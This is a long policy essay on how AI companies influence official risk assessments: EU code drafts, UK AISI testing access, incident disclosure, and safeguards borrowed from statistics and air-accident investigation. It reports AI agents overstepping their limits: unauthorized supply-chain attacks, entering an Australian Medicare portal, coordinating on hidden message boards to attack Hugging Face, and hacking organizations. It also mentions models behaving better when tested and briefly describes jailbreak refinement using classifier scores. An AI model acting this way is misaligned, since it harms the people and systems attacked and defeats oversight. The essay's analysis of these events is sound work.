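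The treatment of discrimination changed the most. The March draft listed it in an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", so companies could choose whether to assess it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the optional appendix also covered privacy, although the AI Act's introductory text mentions both privacy and discrimination.

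The final version partly reversed this. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies must list possible systemic risks from several broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, such as the risk of discrimination. A company must therefore consider discrimination but can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. It cannot rule out the four risks in the first row of the table in this way.

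The experts also abandoned a plan to measure compliance. In December they expected the final code to include detailed performance indicators, which would have let outsiders check whether a company had done enough. By March the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said not to expect them, and had "sharpened" the reporting requirements instead. Officials can learn from a company's report what it did, but without an agreed measure it is harder for them to call the work inadequate. Dropping the indicators may have mattered more than the change to the list, because it affected every risk.

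#### What did people ask for?

Civil society groups mostly wanted the optional risks made compulsory again. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) pointed out that, under the March list, a developer that had not selected an optional risk could refuse to share information about it with European companies building products on its model. Members of the European Parliament who wrote to the Commission expressed "grave concern" that the drafts were narrowing a law they had already agreed (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025).

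Companies disagreed among themselves. Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models, had objected to the list of risks since the first draft and did so again in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft. It wanted companies to be able to concentrate on more immediate risks instead of predicting the state of the technology years ahead. The experts did nearly the opposite in March, when they kept loss of control on the list and made discrimination optional.

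The American government opposed the code more broadly, and Euronews (2025) reported on 30 April that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object. That was seven weeks after the March draft, so the letter itself probably came too late to affect the change on discrimination. The final version, which came after the letter, went slightly further towards what civil society wanted on that point.

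#### The complaint about access

*Coded for Privileged Access*, by LobbyControl and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, makes the fullest case that companies shaped the code. Drawing on interviews and lobbying papers, it concludes that technology companies had "structural advantages" and weakened the rules. The experts' own introduction to the second draft confirms one point, because it lists workshops for the companies that provide the models as a separate part of the process.

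The two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025) and that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). Near the end of the process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access to the text. Their article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, is an opinion piece by people who had taken a side.

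Both the workshops and the shorter list have reasonable explanations. Only a few companies build models advanced enough to fall under the strictest rules, and the experts needed to know whether those companies could run the tests. The European Commission attributed the improvements in the March draft to feedback on the previous one, and the experts said they had focused on simplifying and clarifying the text.

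The law may also have left them less choice than their critics assumed. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the unusually high capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a new one, so a strict reader could conclude that discrimination is a serious harm but not a systemic risk under the Act. CDT thinks this reading is too narrow, and the Act's mention of bias and discrimination supports its view, but a lawyer could have adopted the narrow reading in good faith.

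#### Did lobbying change the code?

The code's drafts provide evidence of the strongest grade. The code meets two of the three requirements that Carpenter and Moss set for a charge of capture, because the December draft provides a benchmark and the March draft moved away from it in a way that reduced companies' work.

The third requirement is proof that companies deliberately caused the change. The workshops gave them an opportunity, and the lobbying papers can show that the companies wanted lighter rules, but neither establishes why the experts moved discrimination and kept the other risks. If companies could have dictated the list, they would presumably have removed loss of control as well, since it is much harder to test for. The experts may have found the companies' arguments convincing, which would be influence without improper pressure.

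Critics also seem to have had some success between March and July. The final text moved towards their position after they complained, but that timing doesn't prove that NGOs changed the code, any more than similar timing proves that companies did.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the code became a weaker warning. People who fear catastrophes may prefer a short list because companies will study each risk on it more carefully, but people who worry about unfair hiring or policing will see a speculative harm replacing a proven one. The March draft softened the official message about discrimination but did not make AI in general sound safer.

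### Do companies gain from alarm?

Some critics think that companies prefer a frightening list of risks. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, about his fear of the technology. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

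Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, answered a week later. He pointed out that the California safety law the company had supported exempted businesses with annual revenue below $500 million. He also said that harming start-ups would make no commercial sense for Anthropic, because it sold its models to tens of thousands of them.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge about small companies. Suppose, for illustration, that safety reporting costs any developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $50 million. Without an exemption, the large company might welcome the rule as a barrier to its small rival. The exemption spares the small company the whole cost, and a company just above the threshold pays the largest share of its revenue, 1%. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over a large competitor that had done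 less safety work, but the competitor could remove most of that advantage by doing the work.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, says the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades. This is useful evidence because the paper's case against a regulator would be stronger if companies often lobbied for them. It adds, however, that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

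Alarm may help companies even if nobody deliberately exaggerates the danger. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that when the public is anxious about a technology, lawmakers hurry to act, realize how little they know and turn to the dominant companies for advice. This applies to any public concern about AI, justified or not, so it is a reason to find independent advisers rather than to play down the danger.

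Companies might also exaggerate a danger to advertise a product, since a model that is too dangerous to release sounds powerful. Official tests can check such claims. The strongest American models completed most of the simulated network attack that UK AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3, so companies that call such models capable hackers are describing them accurately, even if they are also advertising.

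#### Has a company inflated an official text?

The evidence that lobbying has strengthened official warnings about AI is weaker than the evidence that it has softened them. Lutnick overstated the dangers of foreign AI, which suited American developers, but there is no evidence that any developer asked him to. The companies that commented on drafts of the International AI Safety Report could have argued for stronger or weaker warnings, but their comments are unpublished.

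The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models suggests that companies take a risk when they encourage official alarm about AI, because they cannot count on the government to worry mainly about their rivals.

#### Who pays for the warnings?

Much of the pressure for stronger warnings comes from non-profit groups, and some of their money also comes from people with an interest in AI. The most obvious example is Public First, which has received donations from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It got most of its money from a gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has supported many organizations that work on AI safety. Its main funder is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor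 in Anthropic.

An investor in Anthropic could profit from rules that suit the company, and could lose money if a warning frightened customers away from AI. Funding from such an investor is a reason to check a group's claims, as is a think tank's funding from Meta. Donors' motives are often hard to determine. Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future but cancelled a second donation of the same size after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

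Groups outside the AI industry may have simpler reasons to exaggerate. The paper on private governance lists professions whose income AI could threaten, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and journalists, and predicts that some of them will press a regulator for rules that protect their work. A lawyers' association that warned of dangerous errors in AI legal advice might be right about the errors and also want to keep out competitors. To check the warning, an official assessor would need to test the legal advice, and probably only the companies selling it could provide full access.

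## What changes when a few companies control the systems being assessed?

A car-safety agency can buy a car from a dealer, crash it into a wall and publish the result without asking the manufacturer. But an AI tester needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, because the developer has the only copies. Even after the release, when the tester can buy a subscription, the developer can still change the model overnight, block requests that look dangerous or close the tester's account.

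A few American companies make nearly all of the strongest AI models, which are closed, unlike open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. Officials depend on these companies for access to the models, for information about how they work, and often for news that a model has done something dangerous.

### What do testers receive?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Companies sometimes give AISI much more access than customers get. AISI credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing the access it needed to test their safeguards in 2025, including unpublished tools and details of how the safeguards worked.

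Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers the scores from its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous exchanges. An ordinary user who tries two wordings of a forbidden question sees only two refusals. A tester who could also see that the danger score fell from, say, 0.95 to 0.70 would know that the second wording came closer to getting through, and could build on it.

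Anthropic also kept in daily contact with the testers during critical phases, and thinks that sustained work uncovers more complex flaws than a single evaluation. The most useful testing therefore requires a long, close relationship with the company. Under Kwak's theory of cultural capture, such a relationship would also make testers more likely to see the risks as the company does.

Developers don't tell AISI how they train their best models, which makes some results hard to interpret. A model may score well on a test because it was trained on similar problems. It may also have learned to recognize tests and behave better during them, a possibility the institute is studying, according to The New York Times.

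The time testers have with a model also affects what they find. AISI reported in July 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent can use changes its measured ability. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt. A tester with time for 10 attempts has a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and one with time for 100 has a 99% chance. A company could therefore get a more reassuring report by giving testers access late, without interfering with the test itself.

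The tested version may also differ from the one the public gets. AISI's alignment tests in November 2025 included a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. A developer can keep adjusting a model after taking such a snapshot, so readers need to know which version the testers had.

### Who controls what testers publish?

Testing agreements can give companies different rights over a report. A right to check the draft for factual errors and trade secrets is easy to defend. A right to veto publication would remove most of the report's value as an independent assessment, because the company could choose whether to release it. NIST announced the first American agreements in 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. No company is publicly known to have vetoed a report by either institute, but outsiders would probably not hear about a veto.

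When the minister said in October 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 models, the institute's blog had published evaluations devoted to only two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute may have had good reasons, since some of the tests were probably minor and its studies can combine results from several models without naming them. But outsiders can't tell whether the institute itself chose not to publish separate evaluations of the other models or a company asked it not to.

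A company that can refuse access to its next model can deter officials from publishing damaging findings, even without a veto. Suppose that publishing a finding is worth 3 units to the public, and that the company would otherwise allow five more tests worth 1 unit each. If publication has a probability *q* of ending access, the expected loss is 5*q*, so publishing does more good than harm only when *q* is below 60%. Above that, even officials who don't care about their own careers have a reason to withhold the finding.

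This argument is weaker if the institute would also suppress bad results from the later tests, because the public would then gain much less from them. The company might still fix the flaws, but nobody outside would learn how serious they had been or whether the fixes worked.

A company that cut off access would also hurt itself. It would lose the help of skilled testers, such as the AISI team that got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and it might look as though it had something to hide.

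AISI does sometimes publish unwelcome findings about companies it depends on. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks corrupt software that other people rely on. OpenAI had allowed AISI to test Astra only weeks earlier.

### Did the British institute's new name change its work?

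In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In remarks at the Munich Security Conference, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and said the institute's staff were not deciding what counted as bias or discrimination. In a written statement to Parliament, he said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and that other government programmes would deal with bias.

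*U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the change in focus alongside an agreement for Anthropic to help transform public services. Vice President Vance criticized AI regulation in Paris the same week. The timing is the only evidence that Britain was trying to please an investor or an ally.

The institute's later work doesn't suggest that it abandoned the more alarming risks. Ten days after the speech, Kyle's *Letter AI Security Institute* cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI later published a test of whether models could copy themselves without human help, and a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. It also studied how chatbots affect voters, which has little to do with conventional security.

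The message about discrimination weakened, as it did in the March 2025 draft of the EU's code. The government says the institute never focused on discrimination, which makes this less of a loss, but staff can now easily cite the new name as a reason not to start.

### The models that Britain could not test

Voluntary access was unreliable from the beginning. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cites reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access to their latest models that it requested. In 2024 Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons. The committee considered such refusals a breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley Park.

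By April 2026 the arrangement was working much better. AISI was the only government organization outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos. Two days after AISI published its results, the government sent business leaders a letter about the danger and how to respond (Farrell 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*).

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before its release. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

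Later that month, Politico reported a different explanation, according to Mint. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Sean Cairncross, whom unnamed sources had earlier linked with the halt to CAISI's reports, led the office. A senior official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first and that it had applied this policy to every new frontier model.

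Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the same report, attributes the claim to that official and one other person familiar with the matter. Both are anonymous, so this is evidence of the third grade. It is better than most such evidence because the official was defending the request and had no obvious reason to invent it. It is less certain that the request explains Anthropic's decision. The company declined to comment on Politico's report, but had already announced that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

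The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chaired the House of Commons business committee. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". Because of its hacking ability, Mythos 5.1 was available only to approved organizations, and it had looser safeguards than an ordinary product. The letter's reassuring emphasis made it easy to miss that Britain's testers had been unable to examine the model.

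Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September that his committee's July request for a meeting with the institute was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The delay may just have been bad administration, but Parliament can't make up for secrecy elsewhere if it can't question the testers.

The American request had a reasonable purpose, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software is dangerous to share before someone has fixed them, and a government may want to protect its own networks first. Anthropic might also have had doubts about AISI's security. During one of AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, and AI agents had acted against real people and organizations. That could make a developer hesitate to give the same testers a newer version, though there is no evidence that it influenced Anthropic.

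Even if Washington meant only to delay British tests, a delay can have the same effect as a refusal. Someone deciding in the first week of September whether a British hospital should worry about Mythos 5.1 had no independent British findings, and AISI could not make up the lost weeks.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that by 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he didn't name them all (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). When a reporter asked about access, he admitted that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

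The European Union had even more trouble getting access. After lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed in late May to give the bloc's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. The two sides spent months negotiating the terms, and American restrictions on foreign users caused further delay. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but would not receive Mythos 5.1. The EU has more legal power over AI companies than Britain does, but a law that covers products on the European market is little help when the company offers a model only to Americans.

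A government could decide not to ask for access. The Dutch justice minister recommended restraint in using Mythos to look for software flaws, because suppliers set the terms and accepting them would make the country more dependent on American companies. He also suggests, in Security.NL's *Kabinet roept op tot voorzichtigheid bij gebruik van AI-modellen zoals Mythos*, that weaker models may find many of the same flaws. That may be sensible advice for a government defending its networks, but it doesn't help one that needs to know what the strongest model can do.

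### How do officials hear about incidents?

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in. The public learned of it later that month.

The company could not have reported the access in June because it didn't know about it yet, and it needed time after the discovery to find out what had happened. But it notified the government whose system was involved between 10 and 40 days after the discovery, depending on when in August that was. Until then, Australian officials could investigate the access only if they had noticed it themselves.

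The delay also affects official assessments elsewhere. A careful report on AI agents published in early September would have left out the Medicare incident even if nobody had softened it. Readers might have taken the omission as a sign that agents had not entered government health systems.

Victims can sometimes reveal an incident before the AI company does. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. But a victim has to notice the intrusion, and may not be able to tell that an AI agent was behind it.

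Britain had no general legal duty for developers to report such incidents. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked how AISI received systematic information about incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure. Narayan pointed to the institute's collaboration with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

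Byrne's committee answered in a report that November. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the missing duty and the lack of any statutory power to examine models among ten weaknesses. Companies told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model, but each company applies its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has met that threshold.

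### Google's late safety report

At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page model card three weeks later and a longer report in late June.

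Sixty British lawmakers signed a letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". They also objected to its refusal to confirm whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt in AI development, published the letter. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had tested the model.

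Part of the disagreement was about when a model counts as deployed. Google had called the March version a preview and promised a detailed report with the final version. But many people could already use the preview, and the label didn't change the risks to them. The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it.

The timing of the reports is on record, and Google's account of the risks almost certainly came late. This is weaker evidence about official assessments, because the model card was Google's own document. But the public didn't know for months that an official test had taken place, although AISI knew and could presumably have said so. By late October 2026, AISI's blog still had no post devoted to evaluating a Gemini model. An institute can't reassure or warn the public if it leaves the developer to announce a test.

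Like Google, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed little about some models. Researchers also criticized Meta's brief model card for Llama 4, and OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Such decisions leave official reviewers with less evidence, especially those who run no tests themselves.

### Hopes for investment

Governments have reasons to please AI companies even when nobody threatens them. In the speech that renamed AISI, Kyle also promised to create one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation and to end a decade of slow growth. Byrne's committee calculated from international estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. A minister who believes that estimate has reason to worry about a report that might frighten businesses away.

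The same committee used the figure to argue for stricter safeguards. It thought businesses would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it, and that Britain could sell its testing expertise abroad. Economic hopes can therefore lead a government to favour either a mild report or a frank one, depending on whether it thinks customers are more afraid of rules or of AI itself.

Britain is also trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government was investing £1.6 billion in the country's own AI capabilities, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If this succeeds, the government would have a different conflict of interest, because it would be assessing companies it had paid to build up.

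Officials also have a motive to resist warnings that would lower share prices. Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies make up 30% of the stock market and a warning lowers their value by 20%. If other shares didn't move, the whole market would fall by 6%, and so would a pension fund that tracked it. A finance minister might resist such a warning even without being lobbied, because the minister would be blamed for the fall even if it was a justified correction.

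An individual's conflict of interest can grow just as quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it seemed likely to reach a valuation of $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake held since early 2023 would be worth 225 times as much if the company had issued no new shares. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, called his decision to sell his stake "expensive".

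A small number of rich companies can also employ many of the people who advise governments. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the government how it would protect commercially valuable information. ARIA doesn't test models for AISI, so the appointment is little evidence about any particular assessment.

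Nobody has produced a document showing that ministers softened an AI assessment to protect investment or share prices. Anthropic's enormous value also didn't protect it from the June 2026 order, though a company's economic importance may matter more in decisions that attract less attention.

### Do companies withhold products from strict governments?

A company could also put pressure on a government by keeping its products out of the country. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study published by the research organization GovAI, measures how often this happens. It compares the American release dates with those in the EU and Britain for 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

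| Finding | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days | None |

The 71-day wait applied only to the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European software developers could use the model through another route from the day it came out.

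The study counts 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law seems to have been the biggest obstacle, particularly its rules on training models with personal data. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but most of its data comes from before the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

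These numbers show that companies do hold products back when the law makes a release difficult, so officials have some reason to take a threat of withdrawal seriously. They have much less reason to soften a risk report, because the main obstacle was privacy law and the study doesn't attribute any delay to an official warning. Delays also became rarer over time, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026.

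Release dates can't show whether threats work. If a company threatens to stay out of a market and the government gives in, the product arrives on time and the study records nothing unusual. A low rate of delays could therefore mean that companies rarely make such threats or that officials usually yield to them. Minutes of meetings might show which is true.

The researchers also suggest that American national security policy may now limit European access to AI models more than European regulation does. If so, a European government that softened its reports to please the companies might gain very little, because the US government could still block access to the next model.

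### Pressure from governments on companies

Governments can put pressure on companies too. After a dispute with Anthropic over military use, the Pentagon punished the company by designating it a supply chain risk, which threatened to shut it out of defence work. Farrell points out that by April the White House was reportedly seeking access to Mythos, Anthropic's best product, for government agencies anyway.

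The dispute was about the terms of use, not a test result, so it isn't an example of an altered assessment. But it shows other developers what can happen if they refuse a request from the administration. Politico described the September request about British testing as a choice between withholding models from AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. Anthropic had particular reason to take that risk seriously, though this doesn't prove that it decided out of fear.

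The designation also makes later official warnings about Anthropic harder to believe, including the unpublished finding behind the June restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that security specialists opposed the restrictions. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as further evidence that companies need more stable regulation.

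A company that expects punishment has less reason to volunteer bad news about its models. But in July, weeks after the June order, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations.

### The advantages of having few companies

Five companies are easier to watch than 500. An institute with 100 employees could assign 20 people to each of five companies, but with 500 companies it would have only one person for every five. Few industries are small enough for one committee to question most of the leading companies in a day, but AI is. In October 2026 Byrne's committee questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind together, immediately after hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees. AISI gave evidence the same day, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

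If the leading models have similar abilities, testing one also provides evidence about the others. AISI could not examine Mythos 5.1, but its work on GPT-6 Astra gave it a good idea of what the strongest models could do. De Zoete seems to rely on this reasoning when referring to industry-wide jumps. The reasoning is more convincing for ability than for behaviour, because even models from the same company can behave quite differently. Astra, for example, made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

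Competitors have the skill to find faults in each other's released products and a commercial reason to publicize them. But they share an interest in keeping the public from fearing AI in general, and they can't test each other's secret models without permission. Competition is therefore useful alongside official testing, but a poor replacement for it.

Companies have disclosed some embarrassing incidents themselves. Besides Anthropic's admission about the three organizations, OpenAI revealed in August that its agents had coordinated for months on undetected message boards before attacking Hugging Face. These disclosures are evidence that companies don't always hide their failures, but they don't show what share of incidents companies disclose. OpenAI could also keep less secret once Hugging Face had reported the attack.

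Official evidence can also influence companies that have no legal duty to act on it. At the October hearing, OpenAI's representative promised to investigate immediately if AISI or the British security services reported a dangerous model, and said the company could stop its release or training. Anthropic's representative promised to withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing, though Anthropic would decide for itself whether it was. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* adds that both companies warned that they could not always switch off models running on other companies' systems.

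The best evidence that dependence on the companies doesn't always silence AISI is its letter of 29 November to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, which his office published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes AISI's warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". AISI also believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

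Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He had his own reasons to want attention for it, since he hoped to secure an international agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so an alarming statement about the technology may hurt it less than it would hurt the United States. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

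These interests could have encouraged the institute to exaggerate, but it admitted great uncertainty, which makes that less likely. The passages Burnham quoted were also about the whole industry, and a company has little reason to retaliate against a warning that harms its competitors just as much. AISI's report on Astra in September was a harder test of its independence because it named one company's main product.

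## Which safeguards protect an assessment, and how well do they work?

OpenAI did not have to let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra, and the institute did not have to publish its findings. Safeguards are rules that make testing and publication depend less on companies' cooperation and officials' courage. Other fields have used most of these rules for years, so their records are better evidence of how well the rules work than the promises in new AI laws.

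### Release dates fixed in advance

Unemployment figures can embarrass a government as badly as a risk report can. Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics therefore requires official statisticians to announce release dates in advance, and a 2008 order lets ministers see most figures no more than 24 hours early. These rules mainly protect the timing of releases, because people would notice if a minister held bad figures back until after an election. They also leave little time to argue about wording.

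Giving ministers official statistics even one day early caused trouble. The economists Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe found that British market prices tended to move in the right direction shortly before important figures came out, which suggests that someone was leaking the figures or trading on them. The pattern largely disappeared after the Office for National Statistics ended ministers' early access in 2017. An evaluation of an AI model could also move share prices, so letting only a few people read it early would protect investors as well as the text.

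A fixed publication schedule protects the release of figures more than it protects the people who produce them. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak employment figures on schedule. President Trump claimed without evidence that they were rigged, and fired the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The public still got the figures, but her successor has a strong reason to fear publishing weak ones.

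Testers can't set the date of a model evaluation a year ahead, because nobody knows when the next model will arrive. They could instead promise to publish within, say, 30 days of a model's release, and set a fixed date for annual reports. If the British government had publicly announced an October date for its ecosystem assessment, journalists could have asked about the delay on the day the deadline was missed. Publication deadlines don't help with questions that nobody has studied.

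### Scientific-integrity policies

Many American agencies have a policy that forbids political interference with scientific findings and gives staff a way to complain. As written, these policies cover the wording and publication of findings, and often a scientist's right to talk to journalists.

In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the policies of four health agencies. None had procedures that defined political interference or told staff how to report it. The agencies had recorded no formal internal complaints of political interference from 2010 to 2021, which includes the first two years of the Covid pandemic. But employees at three of them told GAO that they had seen what they considered interference. They hadn't reported it because they feared retaliation, didn't know how, or assumed that their leaders already knew.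 A lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that an agency has been free of interference.

A complaint can also be upheld without leading to any change. In September 2019 Trump wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the local weather office contradicted him. Its parent agency, NOAA, which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, then issued an unsigned statement criticizing the office. An outside panel found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the agency's integrity policy. He kept his job, and in 2025 he became NOAA's permanent head.

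Trump's May 2025 order on "gold standard science" directed agencies to drop the Biden administration's changes to these policies. It also called for open data, reproducible results and frank statements of uncertainty, which would help readers of an AI assessment. But it put a senior appointee in each agency in charge of handling alleged violations, so an employee who thinks a political appointee has suppressed a finding may now have to complain to another appointee.

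### Independence written into law

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1974 because investigators may need to criticize the department, which regulates airlines. The board's five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board sends its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so officials can't cut it before Congress sees it.

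The law protects the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) at all four points where pressure can enter. The NTSB must investigate civil aircraft accidents, so nobody can tell it to ignore an awkward one, and it controls the timing, wording and publication of its reports. Congress also reduced companies' motive to interfere by barring the use of those reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

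Accident investigators need manufacturers' knowledge as much as AI testers do. Boeing's engineers may join a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation into a Boeing aircraft, but the board's staff write the analysis. In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters unpublished details about a panel that had blown out of a 737 Max. The NTSB then cut off the company's access to the investigation's information but kept its own power to demand documents. By contrast, an AI company can cut off a testing institute that has only voluntary access.

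International rules on air accidents also offer an alternative to the line-by-line approval of climate reports. Countries with a stake in an investigation, such as the one where the aircraft was built, get 60 days to comment on the draft. If the investigators reject a comment, the country can have the comment attached to the report but can't delete the finding. Investigators who need more than a year must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

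Legal independence doesn't fully protect an agency. In May 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), although the statute allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NTSB also benefits from investigating crashes, which are hard to hide. A dangerous ability in an unreleased AI model is easier to hide, so a statute for AI would have to specify which models the institute must examine.

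### Publication by default

One safeguard is a rule that an institute must publish every finding unless someone gives a written reason to keep it secret. If a finding is kept secret, the institute releases a redacted version, and the secrecy ends on a set date unless someone justifies it again.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, shows how a publication deadline can work. The team tells the software's maker about a flaw privately and normally publishes the details after 90 days. The maker gains nothing by stalling, and by the team's own count, makers fixed more than 95% of the flaws in time. But Project Zero finds the flaws itself and needs nobody's permission to publish them. A government tester that has signed a confidentiality agreement with a developer may not be free to set such a deadline.

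Without a deadline, a government can take as long as is politically convenient to clear a report. In October 2019 a committee of British parliamentarians sent the prime minister its report on Russian interference, which he had to clear before publication. The report came out in July 2020, after a general election. It did mark each deletion with asterisks, so readers could see where text was missing.

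Freedom of information laws are a slow substitute. They led to the release of the emails about PFAS chemicals and the British ecosystem assessment, but have been less effective with AI. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the US government's voluntary framework for testing AI models and reached an agreement in September 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents.

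Even when publication rules work, officials who expect outsiders to read their drafts may write less frankly or settle difficult points by phone.

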